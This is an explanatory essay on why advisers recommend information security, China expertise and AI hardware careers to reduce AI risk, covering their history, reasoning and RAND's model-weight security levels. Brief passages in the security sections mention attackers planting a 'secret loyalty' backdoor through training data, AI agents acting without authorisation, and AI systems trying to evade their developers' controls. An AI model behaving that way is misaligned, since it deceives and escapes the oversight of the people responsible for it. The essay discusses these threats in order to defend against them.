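# Information security, China expertise and AI hardware as longtermist career paths

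## What are these three career paths, and who recommends them?

A small group of advisers recommends careers in information security, China expertise and AI hardware to people who want to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The main adviser is 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to do a lot of good. Staff of Open Philanthropy, a large funder renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, have also published career advice. The recommendations go back to 2018, and 80,000 Hours still listed all three among its AI-focused paths in mid-2026, with information security under the newer title "AI security".

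None of these is a traditional choice for someone who wants to help the world. Most security engineers protect ordinary businesses, and most chip engineers work on making chips faster. The advisers have a few particular jobs in mind within each field.

### Three jobs

Information security is the work of protecting data and computer systems from theft, tampering and unauthorised use. At a company that builds AI models, the most valuable thing to protect may be a model's weights. An AI model starts out as a mathematical structure with a huge number of adjustable values. Training runs data through it and changes those values slightly, over and over, until the output improves. The weights are the final values. RAND, an American research institute, describes them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Anyone who copies the weights can use the model if they have computers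 good enough to run it.

Information security jobs at AI companies exist because a trained model costs very little to copy. 80,000 Hours interviewed Nova DasSarma, whose security job at the AI company Anthropic included keeping hackers from stealing its models. According to the podcast's introduction, training a cutting-edge model cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, while the finished product might take up only a few gigabytes and run on a laptop. The leading models have grown a great deal since then, but they still cost vastly more to make than to copy.

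*AI security*, a 2026 career review by 80,000 Hours, gives examples of theft ranging from a side-channel attack, in which a spy reconstructs secret data from physical traces such as a chip's power use, to an employee copying files to a personal account. Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser, two Open Philanthropy staff members, wrote in 2019 that a specialist would work out who is likely to attack, how, and what they would want, decide which protections matter most, then install, maintain and audit them. In practice that might mean reducing the number of people who can open the weights, watching for unusually large transfers, and asking colleagues to attempt a break-in. Little of this requires deep knowledge of AI. 80,000 Hours thinks a security professional can pick up the AI background much more easily than an AI specialist can learn security, and it recommends the path mainly to people who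 already have security experience or can build it quickly.

The China specialist in this example works at a think tank, an institute that researches policy questions and tries to inform decisions. 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance* describes the job as following AI developments in China and advising policymakers in the United States and Britain through written reports and oral briefings. If the Chinese government issues a new AI framework, like the 2025 document that acknowledges loss of human control as a serious threat, the analyst reads it in Mandarin, works out who wrote it and whether it is binding, and explains it to officials who might otherwise see only a news summary. Experts from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, the Center for a New American Security and the Centre for the Governance of AI have testified before a US government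 commission on China. Think tanks also take part in "track-two" dialogues, unofficial meetings in which experts from rival countries can talk more freely than diplomats.

Mandarin helps, as does a degree in international relations, China studies or security studies. Time in China gives an analyst useful knowledge but may make a security clearance harder to get. 80,000 Hours expects only a small fraction of posts at these think tanks to require a clearance, but significant ties with China can disqualify even a US citizen from those posts. The path also covers other kinds of work, including safety research inside Chinese AI companies and the translation of technical and policy documents.

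A chip engineer who advises a government deals with compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI systems. It comes from AI chips, which are processors designed for the calculations AI needs. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI hardware*, training OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 took thousands of these chips, which can cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Chips are physical objects that officials can count, and a handful of firms dominate their supply chain. A government might therefore use its control over chips, or its knowledge of who has them, to make or enforce rules about AI. People in the field call this compute governance.

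An official who drafts such a rule needs to know whether it would work. For example, they might need to know whether a regulator could tell from a data centre's records that a company had trained a very large model, or whether a chip's location can be proved and whether its owner could fake the proof. The engineer answers such questions, writes policy briefs and helps design monitoring schemes. Becoming good at this takes years of study or work with hardware.

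Engineers who advise governments would mostly be employed elsewhere. The hardware review, whose staffing estimates date from mid-2023, expresses doubt that policy had advanced far enough for governments to hire such experts directly. The most common role was research, often at a think tank in Washington, and some engineers could advise policymakers while keeping a job in industry.

### The advisers

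Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill started 80,000 Hours in 2011, after they gave a lecture in Oxford on choosing a career and several people in the audience changed their plans. The name refers to the length of a typical career, at 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. The organisation publishes career guides and reviews, produces a podcast, runs a job board and does some headhunting for employers. It also offers one-to-one advice, which more than 7,500 people had received by early 2026. It considers itself part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to find the best ways to help others.

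80,000 Hours focuses its advice on people aged 18 to 45 in English-speaking countries who have real choice over what they do, and it aims its list of high-impact careers at unusually ambitious and high-performing people. Its recommendation to become a chip expert is therefore meant for only some of these people.

Coefficient Giving mostly gives away money. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had helped the couple give over $4 billion and had supported AI safety since 2015. The career advice came from individual staff members. Zabel and Muehlhauser said their post on security careers was not an official position, and they were wary of recommending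 anything strongly because they did not know how many people who tried the training would succeed.

These two sources of advice are not independent. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of 80,000 Hours and originally created the framework that 80,000 Hours uses to compare problems, and Zabel and Muehlhauser discussed their reasoning with 80,000 Hours staff. Their agreement in favour of security careers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

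80,000 Hours came to focus on AI because of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists hold that people living centuries from now matter as much as people alive today, that there could be enormously many of them, and that present choices can affect how their lives go. On this view, an event that killed everyone or permanently damaged humanity's prospects would be a far greater loss than the lives of the present generation. So longtermists look for events of this kind that people have some chance of preventing.

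80,000 Hours puts advanced AI at the top of that list, as it has since 2016. It thinks AI will probably be able to do most economically valuable intellectual work by 2040, and perhaps much sooner. It also thinks such systems could help someone seize power or design terrible weapons, and could pursue goals of their own against human wishes. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it announced that its new efforts would centre on AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. In *Longtermism*, 80,000 Hours admits there is a good chance that the argument for longtermism is flawed in some way, and denies that future generations are all that matters.

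Coefficient Giving funds a wider range of causes, from malaria vaccines to farm animal welfare. Zabel and Muehlhauser wrote as part of its work on global catastrophic risks, meaning risks that could kill a large share of humanity or permanently damage its prospects.

### How the advisers judge a career

Before recommending careers, the advisers compare problems by their scale, tractability and neglectedness. Scale is how much better the world would be if people solved the problem. Tractability is how much of the problem doubling the effort would solve. Neglectedness is how few people and how little money are already devoted to it. Coefficient Giving calls scale "importance" and looks particularly at philanthropic money when judging neglectedness.

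In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the three quantities multiply to give the good that one more person would do. Written out in words:

good done per extra person = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per proportional increase in effort) × (proportional increase in effort per extra person)

Crowding affects the last term. One newcomer increases the workforce of a nine-person field by 11 percent, but that of a 9,999-person field by only 0.01 percent. 80,000 Hours explains the idea in its career guide, *Want to do good?*, with the example of a fruit tree, where the first pickers take the lowest fruit and later ones have to climb. It thinks returns to effort most likely diminish logarithmically, which means each doubling of effort produces the same amount of progress, whether the field grows from 10 people to 20 or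 from 10,000 to 20,000.

Suppose each doubling in the number of specialists working on a problem solves another 1 percent of it. The tenth specialist solves about 0.15 percent. The ten-thousandth solves about 0.00014 percent, roughly a thousandth as much, even if she is just as able and works just as hard. The tenth can take on obvious tasks that nobody has started, such as a first reading of the key documents or a first test of the basic defences, but several people are already working on each of those tasks when the ten-thousandth arrives.

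The thousandfold gap depends on the two specialists facing problems of equal scale and tractability. If the crowded problem were a thousand times as large, they would do about equally well. A field may also be empty for a good reason, such as nobody being able to make progress in it. 80,000 Hours also acknowledges that in a very small field, an extra colleague might make everyone more productive.

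The result also depends on how narrowly the field is defined. The world already has many security engineers, but a new one at an AI company might be among the first few to work on a particular danger from AI, and the advisers' case relies on this narrower count. 80,000 Hours itself warns that a carefully chosen narrow problem tends to look better than a broad one. It guards against this by using the same definition throughout, so anyone who counts only the specialists on AI theft must also count only the harm that AI theft could do.

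The advisers ask what would happen if someone else took the job a person is considering. Contributors to the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, define replaceability as how much a role's impact would change if the next most likely candidate held it. 80,000 Hours used to illustrate this with a surgeon who performs a hundred life-saving operations. If the hospital would otherwise have hired another surgeon, the first one's contribution is smaller than a hundred lives. 80,000 Hours later gave replaceability less weight in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), arguing that when a skilled person turns a job down, the employer often has no suitable substitute and leaves the post empty. Zabel and Muehlhauser still apply a version of the test. They think a member of an AI company's security team could do a lot of good if she is better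 than her replacement would be, or if she understands the dangers of AI better.

Personal fit is how likely a given person is to excel at the work. 80,000 Hours weighs it heavily because it believes the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median. In its scoring system, fit alone can change the value of working on a problem by a factor of 100. If that is even roughly right, security is a poor choice for a student who is bored by computers, however neglected the field is. Security work suits people who habitually look for ways a system could fail, China work requires language skills and an ability to see how things look from the other side, and hardware requires strong mathematics and science.

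The remaining consideration is career capital, which 80,000 Hours' *Career capital* defines as the skills, connections, credentials and financial resources that can help a person have a bigger impact later. 80,000 Hours' *Our new series on building skills* (2024) adds character to the list. Career capital matters a good deal to these recommendations because someone may train for years and never get the job that motivated the training. 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths* argues that information security limits the personal downside, because a person who fails to find a high-impact post still has skills that employers want.

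The downside for the world may be less limited, at least in hardware. 80,000 Hours suggests gaining experience at places such as Nvidia, a leading designer of AI chips, but acknowledges that such work could speed up AI progress and that an industry salary can make it hard to leave for a policy job. A chip engineer who never makes that move could build excellent career capital but spend their career speeding up AI progress.

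## How did each path come to be recommended?

80,000 Hours recommended the China path before the other two. In February 2018, *Improving Sino-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks and other key problems*, by Benjamin Todd and Brian Tse, added "China specialists" to the priority paths, the careers that 80,000 Hours ranked highest for impact. 80,000 Hours published the list itself later, naming ten paths that it thought could enable the right person to do an especially large amount of good. The *EA Newsletter* of 6 March 2018 reported the addition of the China path to about 51,000 subscribers.

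AI was only part of the case at that stage. The Chinese government had announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI, but Todd and Tse were also thinking of pandemics, nuclear weapons and factory farming. Few people in effective altruism knew much about China, and organisations that wanted advice struggled to find anyone who understood both. Todd and Tse recommended the path to people who were better at humanities than at quantitative work, and suggested that strong quantitative researchers work directly on AI or pandemics. They left out Russia because its technology industry was weaker, and India because it seemed less likely to lead in new technologies and already had many English speakers who could explain it to outsiders.

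The practical advice rested on little research. 80,000 Hours had commissioned someone to study careers in China for several weeks, and it called the result "very preliminary". The guide, now called *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, mixes text from different periods. It still dates China's 2017 announcement to "last summer" but uses Open Philanthropy's new name, Coefficient Giving.

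### A search that failed

The security path began when Open Philanthropy could not fill a job. In February 2018 it started looking for a full-time security expert to help the organisations it funded, and by June 2019 it had found nobody. Zabel and Muehlhauser explained why in *Information security careers for GCR reduction*. Talented security people could choose among jobs that paid six or seven figures and often involved managing large teams, while Open Philanthropy's job matched no standard title and would do less for a candidate's reputation. Open Philanthropy also knew too little about the field to judge applicants well. It was nervous about showing a stranger the weak points in its grantees' systems, and it worried that grantees would feel unable to turn away someone their funder had hired.

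Zabel and Muehlhauser concluded that it might be easier to train people who already cared about catastrophic risks than to recruit experts who did not. One failed search is weak evidence for this, because several of the obstacles were specific to a grantmaker. A leading AI company could offer pay and prestige that Open Philanthropy could not. Better evidence came from senior security professionals, who kept telling them it was a "seller's market", which would affect every employer. Zabel and Muehlhauser asked for more investigation, which 80,000 Hours was already considering.

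### Six advisers and a list

A year later, that investigation of information security had still not happened. On 26 June 2020, 80,000 Hours posted a list of promising careers outside its priority paths on the EA Forum, and in August it published a version on its own site, *Ideas for high-impact careers beyond our priority paths*. The list included information security and AI hardware, alongside journalism, the history of large social trends, and expertise on Russia or India.

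80,000 Hours made the list by asking six advisers which paths more people in effective altruism should explore and which paths others, including 80,000 Hours, undervalued. It wanted ideas that looked good for the long-term future and that its priority paths did not already cover. There was a presumption in favour of including any idea that met those conditions and came up twice. Staff then spent "a little time" on each idea and wrote up the most promising.

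This is a reasonable way to find careers that an existing list has missed, but a poor way to rank them, partly because careers can easily meet the two-mention rule by chance. Suppose there were 100 plausible careers and each adviser picked ten at random. About 11 careers would get two or more mentions. If each adviser picked only five, about three would. 80,000 Hours did not say how many ideas each adviser offered, and its entries for security and hardware don't give the number of mentions.

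Advisers don't pick at random, but they may have read the same things. The security entry relies on Zabel and Muehlhauser's post, so two advisers who named security could both have been repeating it. An adviser who thought hardware was a waste of time also had no obvious way to say so, and two votes in favour look the same whether the other four people were indifferent or opposed. The poll shows that some well-informed people thought these paths were worth considering, but it can't show that security was better than the careers already on the main list, or how many people should go into it.

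80,000 Hours thought information security might be as promising for many people as the priority paths, but kept it off the main list because it hadn't spent much time working out how people in the field could succeed. It also reported that the security expert Bruce Schneier had argued on its podcast that security would become increasingly important, but doubted that it was especially important for AI or pandemics.

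The case for hardware was even vaguer. The argument was that if AI matters a great deal and chips are an important input to it, people who understand chips will probably find some way to be useful, "even if we can’t foresee exactly the form". 80,000 Hours suggested they could work on forecasting, advice on export policy, and ways for AI developers to prove how much computing power they were using. It had found no research that set out a strategy, so anyone who took this path would have to work out much of it themselves.

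Robert Wiblin, who hosted 80,000 Hours' podcast, gave a reason for publishing such uncertain ideas. In *Consider a wider range of jobs, paths and problems*, also from June 2020, he argued that too many people who wanted to improve the long-term future were aiming at a handful of organisations connected with effective altruism or AI, which could not absorb thousands of recruits. He thought people focused on these organisations because they were visible online, because working among friends feels safe, and because 80,000 Hours had talked about them so much. He feared this led to too little independent thinking, and to people applying repeatedly for a tiny number of posts when they could have been building skills elsewhere.

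Wiblin reprinted the new list and pointed to the variety on 80,000 Hours' job board, which then had 131 positions in AI and 95 in international coordination, many at places his readers had never heard of. He had no count of who was applying where, and said it was his impression that people were crowding around a few organisations. One commenter suggested that they might be doing so because they believed those organisations did most of the good. Another replied that even so, nobody had yet found all the best organisations, and some might not exist yet, so it would help if a few people looked elsewhere.

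Information security only partly fits Wiblin's advice. People can learn it at any large technology company or in government, which spreads them out during training. But those who go on to protect the most advanced AI models still end up applying to a handful of companies.

### From ideas to priority paths

80,000 Hours returned to China before it turned to the other two paths. In February 2022 it published *China-related AI safety and governance paths*, which dropped factory farming and nuclear weapons and covered only AI. 80,000 Hours argues that managing AI safely may require unprecedented international coordination, which China and the United States will not achieve without deliberate effort. It also cites growing interest in AI safety within China, the chance to help pioneer a very small field, and the value of knowing about China when working on other global problems.

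Jarrah Bloomfield's security review followed in January 2023. It opened with the 2016 theft of emails from Hillary Clinton's campaign chair, which began when someone clicked a link in a fake security warning. Bloomfield wrote about protecting many kinds of organisations, including pandemic researchers and grantmakers as well as AI companies, and gave a good deal of advice on getting started.

Three months later 80,000 Hours made information security a priority path. It had talked to people at important organisations, particularly AI companies, who often said that security roles mattered and were hard to fill. It also cited a US government projection that employment of information security analysts would grow by 35 percent between 2021 and 2031. The conversations are more relevant, although employers have their own reasons for wanting more applicants. The projection covers analysts at every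 kind of business, so it suggests that a trained person will find work but is very limited evidence about whether AI companies need them.

Erich Grunewald wrote the hardware review, *Expert in AI hardware*, which also came out in 2023 and set out how people who understand chips could help govern AI. He wrote it as a contractor while working on compute governance at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, as the institute noted in *How Expertise in AI hardware Can Help with AI Governance*. He knew the field from inside, and he was recommending his own line of work. He had far more to draw on than had been available for the 2020 list. By then researchers had proposed ways to monitor large training runs and to build security features into chips. He could also draw on *What does it mean to become an expert in AI Hardware?*, which a graduate student in quantum computing wrote after seeing the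 2020 list and spending about 100 hours looking into the idea. The review recommends it as further reading.

In December 2023, 80,000 Hours had all three paths on its list of 11 priority paths, according to *Which of these career paths will 80,000 Hours list as the highest-impact*, a question on the prediction market Manifold.

Other longtermists gave similar advice, at least on security. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, linked to Zabel and Muehlhauser's 2019 post in both *My current impressions on career choice for longtermists* (2021) and *Jobs that can help with the most important century* (2023). Jeffrey Ladish, a security specialist, commented on a draft of that post. He wrote about security and the long-term future with the compute researcher Lennart Heim in 2022, and contributed to Bloomfield's review in 2023. Like 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy, these advisers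 had been reading and helping one another, so they did not reach their views separately.

### The argument they share

The three recommendations rest on much the same reasoning. How advanced AI turns out may depend on a few places: the companies that build it, the channels between Washington and Beijing, and the offices that write rules about chips. Work in each requires a skill that takes years to learn, and few people who have it are trying to prevent a catastrophe. Someone with both the skill and that motive could make an unusual difference, and the skill is still worth having if the right job never comes up.

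The part about motive is the least obvious. A commenter on Bloomfield's review objected that an AI company that wants its models protected can presumably hire an ordinary security engineer and tell her what it is worried about. Without an answer to this, the commenter pointed out, much of the case for the career fails. Someone with experience of such work replied with the example of a company with altruistic goals, which hired contractors to protect its mission and explained this to them clearly. The contractors still wrote a standard compliance policy that urged staff not to be the reason the company lost a sale. The same person added that many security professionals don't try to defend against governments, the attackers that worry longtermists most.

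Those are good illustrations, but a story about contractors tells us little about permanent staff, who have years to absorb what their employer cares about. The point seems stronger for China. 80,000 Hours observes that foreign policy often focuses on the national interest, so a government could employ many excellent China analysts without any of them asking what would be best for both countries. In hardware, 80,000 Hours knew of few experts working on the relevant questions out of concern about existential risk. That could mean there was a gap worth filling, or that there was not yet much for such experts to do.

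Timing is another weak point. 80,000 Hours says that a China specialist will have a large impact only if four conditions hold: she is in a position to influence key decisions when they are made, she has the judgement to push them the right way, AI turns out to have major upsides or downsides, and coordination is achievable but not so easy that it would happen anyway. 80,000 Hours gives no figures, but if each condition had an even chance and they were independent, all four would hold one time in sixteen. It thinks the typical person on this path will have little impact, and recommends the path for the sake of the rare cases where all four conditions hold. The first two also apply to a chip expert who hopes to shape regulation. A security engineer depends less on a single moment, since she can do useful work whenever someone tries to break in.

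The most believable part of the case for these paths is that they offer good fallback options. Security skills are in demand almost everywhere, a China specialist can move into other policy work or business, and chip engineers are well paid. These options make the advice safer to follow, but they don't make the plan more likely to work. They may even make it slightly less likely, because the demand that caused Open Philanthropy's search to fail will also tempt newly trained altruists to take other jobs.

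### How sure are the advisers?

80,000 Hours gives its career reviews two labels, one for how thoroughly it investigated the career and one for how strongly it recommends it. A thorough investigation can end in a lukewarm recommendation.

| Review | Published | Investigation | Current rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| China specialists (all global risks) | 2018 | Medium-depth | Recommended |
| China-related AI safety and governance | 2022 | Shallow | Sometimes recommended, depending on personal fit |
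| AI security | 2023, rewritten 2026 | In-depth | Recommended for those with security experience |
| AI hardware | 2023 | Medium-depth | Recommended |

The security path has changed the most. In April 2026 80,000 Hours still listed it as "Information security in high-impact areas", but by June it had renamed the path "AI security" and shortened "Expert in AI hardware" to "AI hardware". The content of the security review has also changed. It now opens with Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to hold back its Mythos model, which had found serious flaws in widely used software. The review no longer covers the pandemic laboratories and grantmakers that Bloomfield wanted to protect. It now covers containing an AI system that tries to evade its own developers' controls, and checking that companies and governments keep to agreements about AI, both of which Bloomfield barely discussed.

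80,000 Hours also now recommends security to a narrower group than it did in 2023. Bloomfield explained how someone could start on an IT help desk and work up. In the 2026 review, 80,000 Hours prefers experienced people because it considers the problems too urgent for most newcomers to catch up. The review still has a short section for people early in their careers, which suggests fellowships or quickly mastering one narrow specialism. Overall, 80,000 Hours has examined security more closely than the other two paths.

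80,000 Hours gives AI hardware a plain "recommended" rating, but with more doubt than that rating usually carries. It lists uncertainty about what needs doing and a real possibility of causing harm among the path's drawbacks. It is most enthusiastic about people who already know hardware, and says it is "unclear" whether hardware is the best thing to focus on for someone with no background in it.

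China expertise was the first of the three paths that 80,000 Hours recommended, and it now has the weakest rating, but the record doesn't establish that the advisers lost confidence in it. The broad 2018 guide still has its "recommended" label, while the lower rating belongs to the separate review about AI. Neither explains the difference or gives a date for any change. The lower rating was in place by April 2026, when 80,000 Hours was still using the review's older title. 80,000 Hours may have added the rating later, or it may have been there from the start in 2022, in which case the path was "sometimes recommended" even while it was one of the 11 priority paths.

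The review gives plausible reasons for caution. Besides the low chance of having an impact and the trouble with security clearances, 80,000 Hours warns that one person's mistaken action could set back the whole field, and that work inside a Chinese AI company might speed up a race. Many of these roles also suit only people with the right languages or citizenship, which may be all that "depending on personal fit" means. 80,000 Hours updated the review in early 2026, according to its *Topic archive*, adding new Chinese laboratories and regulations. But it still labels the investigation "shallow", and its estimate of how many people work in the field dates from 2021.

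## Why would security specialists at AI companies reduce catastrophic risk?

The main argument for security careers is still the one Zabel and Muehlhauser made in 2019. They expected leading AI projects to attract increasingly capable attackers, including governments. They thought theft could contribute to a catastrophe by putting advanced AI in malicious or careless hands, and that the threat of theft could make developers hurry.

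### From theft to catastrophe

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can train it to refuse requests for help with a weapon, and can also watch for suspicious users and close their accounts. Someone with a copy of the weights can remove the refusals and run the model where nobody is watching. They also avoid the cost of training and pay only the cost of running the model, which RAND puts at less than half a cent per 750 words or so.

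A stolen model can be dangerous even if the thief doesn't want to hurt anyone. A government that steals a model to catch up with a rival may know little about the model's faults and be in too much of a rush to look for them.

The risk of theft can also lead the original developer to test less. Suppose a company is a year ahead of its nearest rival and wants to spend six months testing a new model. If nobody steals the model, the company can finish its tests and still release first. If the rival steals it after two months, the rival can release at once, and the company has to choose between abandoning its tests and coming second. Even before any theft, an executive who expects one has a reason to cut the tests short. Zabel and Muehlhauser argue that a company with a comfortable lead will be more willing to do extensive safety checks if it is confident that nobody will steal the technology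 in the meantime.

They described this as a common view among people who had studied AI strategy for several years, although those people disagreed about the details and which risks were largest. The argument about testing depends heavily on who gets the extra time, since a reckless company might use it to build something more powerful rather than to look for faults.

The benefit of security also depends on what a thief could get for free. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a Substack post, reports that most known frontier Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. Someone who steals a better model therefore gains only its advantage over the best free one. If free models are six months behind, perfect security keeps a dangerous ability out of general circulation for about six months.

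Protecting a model from theft for even a few weeks could be very valuable. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic held back Mythos in April 2026, began working with a small number of partners to find and repair flaws in critical infrastructure, and released a public version eight weeks later. A thief who copied the model during those eight weeks could have searched for flaws that the partners had not yet repaired.

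Security specialists guard against tampering as well as theft. An attacker might alter training data to give a model a "secret loyalty", so that it works towards the attacker's goals while appearing to serve its owner. In 2026, AI agents acted without authorisation, so the job now also includes guarding against the AI systems themselves.

### Biology, and Bruce Schneier's doubts

Zabel and Muehlhauser made a separate case for information security in biology. Researchers who study defences against dangerous pathogens may record weaknesses so that they can be fixed, but those records would also help anyone planning an attack. Zabel and Muehlhauser thought states were the most likely to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks, and had the impression that many national security experts on biology believed some states were running bioweapons programmes.

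Fear of leaks was already making it harder for Open Philanthropy and its grantees to study important parts of the problem. A specialist could therefore help by making this research safe enough to do, even if nobody ever attempted a theft. A commenter also suggested protecting the machines that make genetic material, since an attacker might take control of one or bypass the checks on customers' orders.

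Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and well-known writer on computer security, responded to the argument on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin and Harris, 2019, *Bruce Schneier on how insecure electronic voting could break the United States*). He agreed that security was a great way to improve the world because so much else depends on it. But he argued that most of the risks people feared from advanced AI already existed in simpler technology. Someone who worries about hackers taking over driverless cars should already worry about ordinary cars with an internet connection. He wanted people to join the field because of problems they could see today, and expected their solutions to apply to later technology.

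Schneier conceded that a difference in degree eventually becomes a difference in kind, and that nobody knew when this would happen with AI. Anthropic's Mythos model is some evidence that it has begun to happen in computer security, his own field. Anthropic claimed that Mythos had found weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser, which is a good reason to guard its weights more carefully than those of a model that recommends films.

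His doubts about secrecy are harder to answer. He said that AI companies' secrets don't last long, that today's best system will be out of date in six months, and that security comes from moving fast. He was even more sceptical about hiding dangerous ideas in biology, because someone in another lab would probably have the same idea within weeks.

If Schneier is right, a security specialist can delay the spread of a dangerous technology but can't prevent it. A delay might be enough for Zabel and Muehlhauser's argument about testing, which only requires the technology to stay secret until the tests are done. But Schneier's alternative of moving fast would conflict with their argument, because a company that relies on staying ahead of thieves can't stop to look for faults.

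Schneier and the advisers disagree less about the job itself. When Wiblin asked whether a specialist could do a lot of good by finding an important organisation and protecting it from a government, Schneier said yes, but he didn't want people to look for the single best place to work. He advised them to choose work that excited them, whereas 80,000 Hours thinks the choice of problem can make an enormous difference.

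### Would an ordinary security engineer do just as well?

Companies routinely hire security engineers, so even if AI companies badly need security, the case for altruists doing this work depends on whether the market would supply enough specialists without them. Zabel and Muehlhauser thought it wouldn't, partly because Open Philanthropy had spent over a year looking for a specialist without finding one.

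A commenter on their post was not so sure, having hired security consultants a couple of times and found it no harder than other hiring. The commenter thought someone who wanted to protect an unusual cloud server setup could probably find help for $200 an hour or more.

Open Philanthropy had reportedly tried a few consultants, but they had not met its needs. It wanted someone who could work out how a government might attack a particular grantee, design partly custom defences, find out which ones staff found too inconvenient, and train people to use the rest. It had struggled to find experienced people who readily adapted their usual methods to these threats.

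A grantmaker also had difficulty finding one person to serve several small organisations with different needs. A large AI company doesn't have this problem because it can employ a security department and divide the work among specialists, some of whom may never need to think about catastrophe.

The argument about motive continued under Bloomfield's 2023 review. The practitioner who had described contractors writing an unsuitable compliance policy also recounted a conversation with the head of security at a large technology company about AI start-ups and the damage that a leak of powerful technology could do to the world. The head of security recommended, among other things, that AI companies buy cyber insurance. When the practitioner pointed out that insurance would not stop a foreign state from using a stolen language model to brainwash its citizens, the head of security first replied that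 nobody could sue the company over that anyway, then agreed.

The practitioner didn't think this was callous. People in corporate security are used to protecting the company, and most of the harm from a stolen AI model might fall on everyone else. Still, the head of security accepted the point in a single conversation. If one conversation is enough to explain the problem, a company could explain it to each person it hires.

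The person who first raised the objection drew much the same conclusion. If skilled people merely fail to understand the stakes, a small consultancy could teach organisations how to brief their contractors, and relatively few altruists would need to learn security. Another reply was that every organisation should have one person responsible for security, with the power to make decisions, which a consultant often lacks. That is a good argument for a motivated head of security, but a weaker one for filling the whole team with altruists. It also offers little help to a new graduate. The practitioner observed that the people who can do this job tend to be senior, while most people in effective altruism are early or midway through their careers.

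A security specialist's motives probably matter most when security is inconvenient. Someone who believes a stolen model could cause a catastrophe will argue harder for a measure that slows her colleagues down. But an engineer no longer has to be a longtermist to know which attacks to expect, because in 2024 RAND published a list of the ways a government might steal a model.

80,000 Hours said in 2023 that many of the organisations it had spoken to wanted to hire people who cared about reducing the risk of catastrophe. It now prefers people with security experience, and its 2026 review mentions a focus on catastrophic risks only among several "other things that help". A commenter made a similar suggestion in 2019, to persuade established security people to worry about catastrophes, but added that this might not be easy because many security people they knew thought effective altruists were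 wrong about these risks.

### What it would take to keep out a government

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) gives the most detailed public account of the task. It draws on interviews with 32 people, including security staff at leading AI companies and government specialists, and identifies 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing a password to bribing an employee or seizing the building by force. One $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

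RAND then defined five security levels according to the attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make the weights hard to copy, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
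| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, tests of employees' integrity, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except when serving users, bodyguard-style protection for key staff, eight independent layers |

Engineers might make a model harder to steal by limiting how fast data can leave the hardware that stores it. This could work because a large model's weights take up terabytes, while the text it sends to users is tiny. If the weights fill one terabyte and the hardware lets out at most one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy them, even with no other traffic on the connection. At a tenth of that speed, the theft would take almost four months, and someone might notice in that time.

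Experts disagreed sharply about this idea. Some thought it would be very effective and barely affect legitimate users, while others thought it would seriously harm legitimate use and wouldn't work. Some also wanted to reduce the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others thought was unnecessary or unrealistic.

RAND stresses that strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for weak protection against another. If a thief tries ten separate routes, each with a 10 percent chance of success, all ten will fail about 35 percent of the time. A specialist who completely closes one route raises that figure to about 39 percent, a useful but modest gain. But if the company has closed nine routes and forgotten a copy of the weights on a poorly protected server, the specialist who finds that copy may prevent an otherwise certain theft.

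A specialist's value depends heavily on whether she notices something her colleagues have missed. This partly supports the advisers' belief that people who worry about attacks by governments are especially useful. RAND found that eight of its 38 kinds of attack were probably feasible for states but beyond ordinary criminals and insiders, so a security team that thinks only about criminals could overlook all eight.

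Even a very good team might fail to keep out a determined government. RAND concluded in 2024 that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible", and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts' views ranged from thinking the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker to thinking no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers.

Imperfect security can still prevent theft. In 2019, Schneier thought the American National Security Agency could get into almost any computer it wanted, but that Google was probably secure against most attacks by governments. Attackers have limited budgets and other targets, so a defender can succeed by making a theft cost more than it is worth. However, governments would pay more to steal AI models as the models become more powerful.

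Securing a model's weights does not protect the techniques used to build it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) explains that these techniques are harder to protect because they exist in documents, conversations and researchers' heads. Between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who stole two years' worth of techniques could train an equally good model with an eighth of the computing power. The paper recommends dividing up information so that few people know everything. At higher security levels, this might mean restricting researchers' travel and communication, which most researchers would probably dislike.

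### How secure are AI companies now?

On Anthropic's published security scale, ASL-2 is meant to stop opportunistic thieves, and ASL-3 sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. Anthropic announced in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) that it was applying ASL-3 to a model, Claude Opus 4, for the first time.

Anthropic's ASL-3 is not equivalent to RAND's SL3, despite the similar name. SL3 covers insiders, including disgruntled employees. Anthropic's standard originally excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but in the same month that Anthropic announced the new protections, it extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, calling this a minor revision. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk, so a company could meet the revised standard and still be vulnerable to one of the threats that worried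 them most.

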